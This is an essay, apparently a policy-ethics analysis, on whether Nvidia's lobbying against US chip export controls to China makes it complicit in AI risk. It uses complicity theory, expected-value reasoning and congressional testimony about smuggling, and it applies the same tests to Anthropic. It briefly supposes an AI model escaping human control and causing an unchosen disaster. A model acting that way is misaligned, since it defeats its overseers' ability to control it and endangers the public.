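Gardner's hitman is a problem for this defence, because the hitman was also free to refuse, and that doesn't clear the man who paid him. Gardner holds that a free choice can be caused, like any other event. A causal chain breaks only when something abnormal intervenes, and there is nothing abnormal about officials granting what a lobbyist has worked for months to get. Blomberg, another philosopher, argues that a man who has someone killed through another free agent isn't, for that reason alone, less blameworthy than a man who pulls the trigger himself. The first man and his agent can both be fully to blame, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to divide between them.

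However, both examples involve someone who wants the victim dead, whereas nearly everyone who lobbies over chips would be horrified by a catastrophe. Unlike a hitman, officials also have the job of judging the request. They can consult intelligence that a company never sees and hear from its opponents. A builder who submits an honest soil survey and gets planning permission can reasonably rely on the planning officer's judgment to some extent. If the hillside later collapses, both may have made a mistake, but the builder didn't evade the check meant to catch it.

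If the builder hid a survey showing that the hill was unstable, the officer's approval would hardly protect him. The officer isn't responsible for what he couldn't have known, and the builder remains fully responsible. Sam and Jim's case is similar, except that Sam uses a threat instead of a lie. So official approval doesn't remove a lobbyist's responsibility for harm, but it makes honesty matter a great deal. A supplier leaves the decision to officials if it tells them truthfully what its chips can do and who is likely to buy them, but it takes part of that decision away if it exaggerates a rival's output or plays down smuggling.

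### A right to petition

Companies can have a legal right to lobby and still deserve blame for how they do it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, including for companies that lobby for their own profit. In 1961, the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* that antitrust law didn't apply to a publicity campaign that railroads had run to turn lawmakers and the public against the trucking industry. The campaign had relied partly on articles that appeared to come from independent groups, and the Court called this deception reprehensible.

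The reasons for the right do bear on blame, however. A government that heard only from a rule's supporters would make worse rules, and the companies affected often know things that officials need to know. If giving advice that might raise a risk made people complicit in that risk, cautious people would stop giving advice. Some critics of the chip controls think the controls make a dangerous race more likely, and a government that cares about safety needs to hear from them.

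That is a good reason to go easy on people who argue honestly for a mistaken view, but not on people who mislead officials, because misleading them makes their decisions worse. A supplier may even have a stricter duty of candour than other petitioners. Lepora and Goodin say that a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer is more to blame than other swimmers who do the same, because rescue is the lifeguard's special duty. A chip company has no such job, but it often knows better than anyone what its products can do, and officials rely on it to tell them.

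### Harder cases

Suppose an economist with no ties to the chip industry argues, as Huang does, that bans help Huawei, and her article persuades officials to loosen the controls. If the controls were protecting people, she has added to the danger as much as a lobbyist could, and perhaps more, because officials tend to trust someone with nothing to gain. If anything clears her, it is that she studied the evidence carefully and came to a reasonable conclusion, so she couldn't have been expected to avoid the mistake. A paid lobbyist who had done the same would be just as blameless, but his pay gives people a reason to doubt that he was as careful.

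The supplier he works for also goes on to sell the chips, but the economist doesn't. Selling them is a separate contribution that comes closer to the harm.

Suppose an arms maker lobbies successfully against an embargo and sells more shells to a government that is shelling its own towns. The company is complicit whether or not it approves of the shelling, because it knows who the wrongdoer is, what the wrong is and how its product will be part of it. Chip sales are harder to judge, because most chips will do harmless work and the dangerous model may never exist. They would be closer to the arms sale if the customer were a laboratory that had already released a model able to help people make pathogens and refused to test the next one.

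Suppose a company fights a safety rule that it has good reason to believe is useless. If the rule would require a printed warning on every AI chip, and the company is right that the label would prevent nothing, then defeating the rule endangers nobody. The company isn't complicit in anything, even if it only wanted to save on printing. Suppose instead that the rule would require a tracking device, and the company's engineers have good evidence that smugglers could disable it in minutes. If the engineers are wrong, the company has raised the risk, but under Lepora and Goodin's scheme it isn't to blame because it wasn't culpably ignorant. A company that stopped testing as soon as it got the result it wanted wouldn't have that excuse.

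Suppose a chip company testifies in favour of stricter limits, loses, and then ships China every chip the law allows. It may have contributed more to the danger than a rival that lobbied against the limits and sold nothing, because its chips are in the Chinese data centres. The company can answer that if it held back alone, a competitor would take the orders, whereas a law would bind them both. Gardner wouldn't accept that as a justification unless the company sold in order to keep the competitor out. But its testimony counts in its favour as the kind of response to its own complicity that Stanbury and colleagues ask for, provided it was a serious effort to change the law.

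Anthropic is in much the same position. It asks Congress to make every frontier developer slow down while it continues to build more capable models, and its own promise to delay depends partly on what competitors do. Anyone who accepts that defence from Anthropic should also accept it from a chip seller that sincerely lobbies for controls, though it doesn't apply to a seller that lobbies against them.

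### Nuclear weapons, reactors and chips

Dario Amodei has compared selling Nvidia's chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If the comparison were accurate, most of these distinctions would be unnecessary, because someone who knowingly helped North Korea buy warheads would share the blame for whatever it did with them. Huang rejects the comparison, and he has to, because making a buyer dependent on American technology would not justify selling it warheads.

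The comparison between chips and warheads is weakest on what each is used for. A warhead is useful only for killing people or threatening to, so its seller knows that any use will be grave. An H200 chip can be used to recommend videos, read medical scans or train a dangerous model, and its seller usually won't know which. Unlike a warhead, which is a finished weapon, a chip is also several steps from doing any harm.

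The buyers are different too. Selling warheads to North Korea would give a small, isolated state more of the most destructive weapon there is. China already has capable AI models and its own chip industry, and selling it chips increases its compute. A closer nuclear comparison would be selling enrichment equipment to a country that already enriches uranium. Amodei could reply that for the most powerful AI, the amount of compute is what matters.

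He has a stronger argument about whether the buyer could get the product anyway. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 despite decades of efforts to prevent it, and hardly anyone concluded that the United States should have sold it one. The fact that a determined country will eventually get something is, by itself, a poor reason to supply it now. Huang also argues that refusing to sell strengthens the rival supplier, which has no real parallel with warheads. But that matters less while Huawei can't meet existing demand.

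Amodei's comparison also depends on how dangerous he expects AI to become. If AI soon gives its owner as much destructive power as a nuclear arsenal, the many harmless uses of chips won't settle whether to export them, just as the medical uses of radioactive material don't settle who should have bombs. AI could be worse in one respect, because a model that escapes human control could cause a disaster that nobody chose, while a warhead is dangerous mainly when someone decides to use it.

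That point also counts against the comparison as Amodei uses it. No government would let private companies compete to build warheads, yet Anthropic trains its models on advanced chips in a commercial race with other American companies. He can reply that he would rather democracies had such power than dictatorships. That is a reasonable answer about misuse, but it doesn't help much with loss of control, which depends on how careful the developer is.

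Nuclear power stations are a closer parallel to AI chips than warheads are. In 2007 the American company Westinghouse agreed to sell four reactors to China, which had been a nuclear-armed state since 1964. American law allowed the sale under an agreement that limited the technology to peaceful use. Lobbying for the sale on those terms wasn't complicity in spreading nuclear weapons, but lobbying to remove the terms might have been, if the lobbyist knew what they were meant to prevent.

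By the same standard, lobbying to sell chips without limits on military users or remote access is much harder to excuse than lobbying for the sales themselves. Opposing a requirement to test dangerous models before training on the chips would be even harder to excuse, but the H200 rule contains no such requirement.

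## How contested evidence and self-interest bear on Nvidia's blame

How much blame a lobbyist deserves depends largely on what he knew or should have known, and nobody knows for certain whether the chip controls make a catastrophe less likely. The controls might also do harm, which weakens the argument a critic might make that, with so much at stake, Nvidia should not fight a measure that might help.

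### Why caution doesn't settle the matter

Suppose the controls have a 60% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by two, perhaps by provoking a careless race. With these invented numbers, the controls would probably help, but the expected change in risk is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2 percentage points, so someone who only wants to reduce the risk should still oppose them.

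It doesn't take much to reverse the answer.

| Illustrative case | Chance that controls help | Cut in risk if they help | Rise in risk if they hurt | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | +0.2 |
| More confidence that they help | 0.7 | 1 | 2 | −0.1 |
| Smaller harm | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.04 |
| Larger benefit | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2 | −0.04 |

With the sizes in the first row, the controls are worth having only if they have more than a two-thirds chance of helping. Nobody can estimate that chance to within seven percentage points, so two careful people who fear the same catastrophe can easily disagree about the controls.

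The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains the best-known version of the precautionary principle, which is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious harm. This is good advice when a measure mainly costs money, but it gives no guidance when the measure might cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005).

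Supporters of the controls have a better argument, which is that Washington can lift the controls later but can't recall chips already sold. Suppose the controls have a 60% chance of doing good, scored as −1, and a 40% chance of doing harm, scored as 2. Suppose also that we will know which in a year, and that a fifth of the benefit or harm depends on what happens in that year. If Washington keeps the controls and lifts them only if they prove harmful, the expected change is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0.4, or −0.44. If it lifts them now and restores them only if they prove useful, the expected change is 0.6 × (−0.8), or −0.48, which is slightly better. But if a year of sales permanently lost two-fifths of the benefit, because the chips go on working, lifting them now would give −0.36, and keeping them would be better. So it matters which mistake is harder to undo, and people disagree about that too.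 Chips sold during the year would still be in Chinese data centres, but so would any factory that Huawei built with extra revenue from the controls still be in China.

All this protects an honest opponent of the controls from blame, but it should also make us more suspicious of an opponent with money at stake, because a small bias is enough to change such a finely balanced answer. Someone whose unbiased estimate would be 70% only has to drift to 65% to conclude that the controls do harm, and he can do that without lying. Jensen Huang complained on an earnings call last year that a $50 billion Chinese market was effectively closed to American industry, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026), a machine-edited version of a CTV News report.

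### What an interested party owes

In 1877 the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. People have told him she may not be seaworthy, and an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that she has survived many storms, decides that it would be ungenerous to suspect her builders, and comes to believe sincerely that she is safe. She sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths, and thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe she was safe on the evidence he had.

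If Clifford is right, Huang could be correct about Huawei and still deserve blame for how he came to believe it, or be wrong and deserve none. But Clifford's shipowner could have had his ship inspected, while nobody can check now what the Chinese chip industry will look like in 2032. So a chip company's duty has to concern the evidence it can get, such as where its chips end up.

Philosophers disagree about how much to blame someone for failing to find something out. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) begins with a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving too much oxygen, which he would have known not to do if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith calls the earlier failure a "benighting act" and asks whether the blame for it carries over to the injury. Gideon Rosen's *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) argues that ignorance is blameworthy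 only if it results from something the person did while knowing it was wrong. On Rosen's account, an executive who lazily assumed that her company had checked enough would escape blame. Lepora and Goodin would blame her, because their formula for an accomplice's blame treats avoidable ignorance as knowledge.

Rosen's condition seems too generous for companies. A firm can organize its work so that no single person ever knowingly neglects anything, and under that condition it would be blameless no matter how little it found out.

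Self-interest makes this worse because people rarely notice its influence. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want to reach a conclusion can usually do so only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. Their desire affects which memories and arguments they draw on. A motivated belief can therefore have good arguments behind it, and sometimes it is true. Nvidia's profit from its position doesn't refute that position, though it may have influenced it even if the company's arguments are good.

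A company can't decide to be unbiased, but it can take steps that would expose a bias. It can look for evidence against its position and report what it finds. It can describe its opponents' reasons in terms they would recognise, because it can hardly have weighed an argument that it has misdescribed. And it can ask whether it would hold the same view if the opposite view were more profitable. Outsiders can't test that directly, but they can look for cases where the company's stated principle conflicts with its profits and see which it followed.

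### How Nvidia described its opponents

In September 2025 the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana. Nvidia had real grounds for objecting. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) reports that the draft required chip companies to give American buyers first refusal before selling abroad, even to allies. It also reports that the draft required officials to refuse export licences for any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, wherever the buyer was. That would have stopped foreign sales of the H100, which was already being superseded.

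People without Nvidia's stake also objected. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* called the bill protectionism and said it addressed a shortage that didn't exist. But this objection is only partly independent of Nvidia, because CSIS's evidence that there was no shortage includes Nvidia's own assurance that it never deprives American customers.

Nvidia's lobbying campaign instead cast the bill as the work of "AI doomers", a Silicon Valley label for people who think AI could destroy humanity, and told Republicans that the idea came from the paranoid left. In its comment to Tom's Hardware, the company said that the earlier diffusion rule had been "based on doomer science fiction" and accused unnamed pundits of "feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply". The article was about the bill, so readers would naturally apply the science-fiction remark to the bill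 as well as the diffusion rule.

The "doomer" label doesn't fit the diffusion rule or the GAIN AI Act well. Officials had presented the diffusion rule mostly as a way to keep America ahead. When Nvidia first attacked the rule, in January 2025, it objected to the government dictating how companies design and sell mainstream computers, which is a fair thing to argue about but has nothing to do with doomers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backed the GAIN AI Act, argued that AI chips were scarce, so every one sold abroad was one that Americans couldn't use, an argument that doesn't depend on AI being dangerous.

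The label had a small basis in fact. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Banks's office had hosted a fellow from the Horizon Institute, a nonprofit with links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. The office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. A source close to the institute said its fellows disagree about export controls and that some have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. Even if the fellow had written the whole bill, officials would still have needed to know whether chips were scarce.

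Nvidia knows its own orders and factory bookings, so it was better placed than anyone to tell Congress whether its sales to China reduced its supply of other chips. It flatly denied to reporters that selling the H20 there had done so. A company that wanted Congress to get this right could have offered its figures to an auditor both sides trusted.

In a milder statement that same week, printed in Tom's Hardware (2025), Nvidia conceded that the bill "may have good intentions" but called it another version of the diffusion rule. So the company was able to disagree without the insult.

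By November the bill's sponsors had narrowed it. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that the new version put American orders ahead of exports to "countries of concern" such as China and exempted some trusted buyers, and that Amazon and Microsoft, which buy huge numbers of chips, liked the changes. White House officials still called lawmakers, including the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, to ask them to oppose it. Congress left it out of the defence bill, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described the decision as a massive lobbying win for Nvidia.

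The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China made Nvidia certify that those sales would not delay American orders, which is close to what the GAIN AI Act would have required. Nvidia applauded the decision to allow the sales, citing jobs and manufacturing, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday. To sell to China, it had accepted a safeguard against a problem that it said didn't exist. By 30 November 2026 the company was saying it had always supported "first and best access" for customers in the United States and allied countries, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Perhaps it always favoured that outcome and opposed only the law, but if so, it left that out of its statement.

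Huang made some of his case where opponents couldn't hear it. He told House members on 1 December 2026 that he had regularly deleted his messages, including those with President Trump, and would now keep them, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). They also asked him about a $25 million donation towards Trump's White House ballroom, which he said the White House had solicited. Nobody has shown that the donation bought a decision, but it can't be defended the way corporate lobbying usually is, as a means of giving officials information they need.

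Huang's prepared statement for that session is much fairer to his opponents than the 2025 campaign was. In the full text, printed in The Business Times' *‘I take full responsibility’*, he says that he respects those who disagree with him, that the policies involve "real risks and difficult trade-offs", and that his job is to explain his judgment, acknowledge the risks and help the government decide. That is almost exactly what an interested party should do. But he doesn't say what the risks are, beyond remarking that access to advanced technology carries some, and he doesn't mention the possibility that AI itself could cause a catastrophe. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), the shorter text he gave the Senate two days later, leaves out the respect for critics, the trade-offs and the argument about Huawei.

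### What Nvidia said about smuggling

Chip smuggling is the best test of Nvidia's openness to contrary evidence, because it is a factual matter that Nvidia was in a position to investigate.

When Anthropic called for stricter enforcement in spring 2025, it mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). The lobster example was easy to mock, but mocking it did not answer Anthropic's main claim that shell companies and smugglers were getting restricted chips into China.

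In November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee under oath, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said the chips are diverted far down the supply chain, among his customers' customers' customers, and maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted any.

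Lawmakers questioned him because US officials reportedly suspect that a customer's former executive, with whom he had an affair, has ties to Chinese intelligence. He says he never believed this, and nobody has proved it. The customer is what matters for Nvidia's policy conduct. It is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and had been buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

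Huang testified that Nvidia had tried to inspect Megaspeed's shipments, which often sat in boxes for weeks or months before being set up. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports him saying that Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed was unwilling to have every box examined. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* dates this to June 2025 and reports that Huang had known since some time in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed.

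Five months before Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found no diversion, Nvidia stopped selling to a very large customer that wouldn't let it look in the boxes. His statement may have been literally true, since Nvidia says it still has no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and the Justice Department hasn't finished its inquiry. But anyone trying to judge whether chips were getting past the controls would have wanted to know about that refusal. Huang says he learned of the listing "sometime later" and can't recall when, so he may not have known about it when he spoke to Bloomberg, even though the company did.

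Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that a person is willfully blind only if he believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. The public evidence doesn't establish that Huang did this, and some of it suggests otherwise, since Nvidia sent inspectors and dropped the customer. It dropped the customer a year and a half before the hearings, when there was no scandal to force it to, although it may have wanted to stay out of the government's investigation.

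A weaker charge, closer to the case of Smith's doctor, is easier to support. Huang portrayed Teter to lawmakers as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he wasn't in charge of it. If neither man thought that finding out was his job, both could be honestly ignorant and the company could still be at fault for the arrangement. Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board. Huang told the Senate that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently" where Nvidia stood in geopolitics. That is hard to believe, because he had spent years in Washington arguing that chip sales decide which country leads the world in AI.

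The senators' case against Huang concerned export law and military rivalry, not danger to humanity. At the hearing, titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage", the chairman, Tim Scott, told him that the United States must not lose the race to control machine intelligence. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she wanted to rein in AI development but treated that as a separate matter, arguing that no American wants the Chinese military to have American AI, whatever they think of AI regulation. Both speeches are in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. A finding against Nvidia on these grounds would bear on AI safety only indirectly, as evidence of how the company treats facts it would rather not find.

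### Where Nvidia's principles and profits come apart

Most of Nvidia's policy positions before November 2026 were also the ones that would let it sell the most chips. It opposed the diffusion rule and the GAIN AI Act and sought licences for the H20 and the H200. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that it also asked, without success, to sell China its far better Blackwell chips. We would expect this pattern both from a company that cares only about revenue and from one that sincerely believes American chips should be everywhere, so we can't use it to determine which Nvidia is.

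Nvidia's opposition to chip kill switches is similarly ambiguous. In August 2025 some policymakers wanted exported chips to include a remote off switch to reduce misuse. Nvidia replied that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, because hackers would find it (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Many security engineers with no financial stake would agree. But Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers would be less keen on a chip that Washington could switch off.

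Huang's remarks about AI risk are harder to defend. In July 2026 he told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" and that scaring people away from using AI was the greater danger (*Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). He urged officials not to restrict the technology because of scenarios that haven't materialised. Many people doubt that AI will destroy us, and Huang may be right to. But if officials wait for an extinction scenario to materialise, they will be too late to prevent it. Huang also doesn't apply this standard to his own warnings, since a world that runs on Huawei's chips hasn't materialised either.

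Huang has also told members of Congress that differing state rules on AI would hold back progress, according to a 3DTested article that appears to be a repost from Tom's Hardware. He could hold that view and still want one strong national law, but it is less clear whether he does. In his House statement he asks for "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" for both open and closed models, which is more than he had usually conceded, but he doesn't say who should evaluate the models or what should happen to one that fails.

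Nvidia could do some of this itself. It owns Hugging Face, the main site from which people download open models. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* points out that anyone can download versions of leading Chinese models there with the safeguards removed. Security researchers use these to find vulnerabilities, so removing them all would hinder that work. But Nvidia could require an evaluation before hosting the most capable ones, without waiting for Congress. Nvidia also benefits commercially from open models, because everyone who runs one needs chips, so its policy at Hugging Face is a fairly good test of whether it will put safety ahead of sales.

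Huang's dependence argument is that refusing to sell China chips pushes it to build its own. By the same reasoning, refusing to sell it chipmaking machines should push it to build its own machines. Someone who held this principle regardless of his profits would at least have to consider selling China the machines, which would help Huawei compete with Nvidia. There may be a good reason to treat the two differently. For instance, a machine lets China make chips for years, while a chip only replaces one that Huawei would have made. Huang could give that reason, but his statements to Congress include only the half of the argument that favours selling what Nvidia makes.

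On an earnings call on 17 November 2026, five days after Huang resigned, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, including the H200, to China. She gave no reason. Those sales had reached $2.4 billion in a single quarter, so if Nvidia stopped because it thought them dangerous, that would be strong evidence that it puts something above revenue. But Beijing was keeping most of the chips out anyway, and Nvidia was in the middle of a scandal about China, so giving up the sales may have cost it little. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said only that national security was changing its market and that the next chief executive would have to navigate "very carefully". The board reinstated Huang six days later.

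A week after that, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets them verify the chips' identity and location for government audits. It also said that it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips may go to countries of concern and how many, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. This was a large concession, since Nvidia had just spent a year resisting Congress on that question, and it came the day before Huang was due to testify.

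Concessions made under pressure are weak evidence of motives, but they can still make people safer, and Nvidia deserves credit for them on that basis. The tool has existed since 2025 and already covers more than 100,000 chips, so Nvidia was working on the problem while still playing it down in public.

Huang's sentence that "national security must set the boundaries" should be read the same way. Taken literally, it means he no longer disputes Washington's right to refuse sales, and he adds that not every sale should go ahead. Almost nobody in the debate had denied that. The dispute was over where the boundary should lie, and Huang still argues in the same statement that restrictions help Huawei.

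The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is even weaker evidence. Nvidia signed it along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Huang had called fears of extinction nonsense two months earlier, so he may have reconsidered, or he may not have wanted to be the one who stayed away. Nvidia did set up a board committee on national security and export controls, but announced it in November, on the same day as the halt in sales.

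### Anthropic under the same tests

Anthropic has an interest in the controls too. It competes with Chinese developers, and it needs enormous numbers of chips, which are in short supply. If making H200s for China displaces newer chips, as the Institute for Progress expects, Anthropic is one of the companies that would lose supply. Nvidia accused Anthropic in 2025 of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", and Huang made the same complaint about unnamed companies in July 2026.

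Anthropic also has influence in Washington. In February 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, met Elizabeth Warren, who afterwards announced a bill with Jim Banks to ban the sale of certain AI chips to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). The partnership of a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican is one more reason to doubt that the controls come from the paranoid left, but it doesn't show that Amodei's advice was disinterested.

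Anthropic has also argued for the controls on grounds other than safety. In the 2025 post that Nvidia mocked, it wrote that "maintaining America's AI dominance" depended on keeping an advantage in compute, and it supported the diffusion rule as a way to extend that lead. Having argued in those terms, Anthropic can't fairly treat everyone who resists the controls as an opponent of AI safety.

Anthropic has a mixed record of treating its opponents fairly. Its story about chips smuggled alongside live lobsters was vivid, but it gave Nvidia a way to avoid the serious part of the smuggling claim. Amodei's comparison of chip sales to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons makes the other side sound monstrous rather than mistaken, and nobody in the dispute would recognise it as a description of what they want. But Amodei has usually answered the argument that chip sales keep China dependent on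 American technology. Nvidia's 2025 campaign did less to answer his side's arguments.

Anthropic should worry most about its openness to evidence. Amodei took DeepSeek's success under the controls as a reason to strengthen them, and supporters take the lag in Chinese models as proof that the controls work. Both can be true, but if every outcome counts in favor of the controls, someone should say in advance which outcome would count against them. Anthropic could name a level of Chinese chip production above which it would agree that the controls had backfired. To his credit, Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the whole strategy might prove futile. That admission deserves more weight than his confident statements because it went against his interest. Huang's concession about smuggling deserves more weight than his denials for the same reason.

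Anthropic's support for chip controls doesn't show whether it would keep its position if that hurt its profits, because the controls cost it almost nothing. Its other conduct gives some evidence. Anthropic is short of chips, so it takes some risk by campaigning against Nvidia, one of its major suppliers. It also delayed its own training run and has asked Congress for waiting periods that would bind it along with everybody else. Apart from dropping Megaspeed, Nvidia's record shows no comparable sacrifices. Critics answer that strict rules could entrench the companies that are already ahead. That explains the lobbying better than the delay, which American rivals had no obligation to copy.

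Anthropic's Dario Amodei would probably oppose chip sales even to a Chinese laboratory that had passed outside inspection, because he also fears what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI. That position is consistent and may well be right, but a company that simply didn't want the competition would take the same one.
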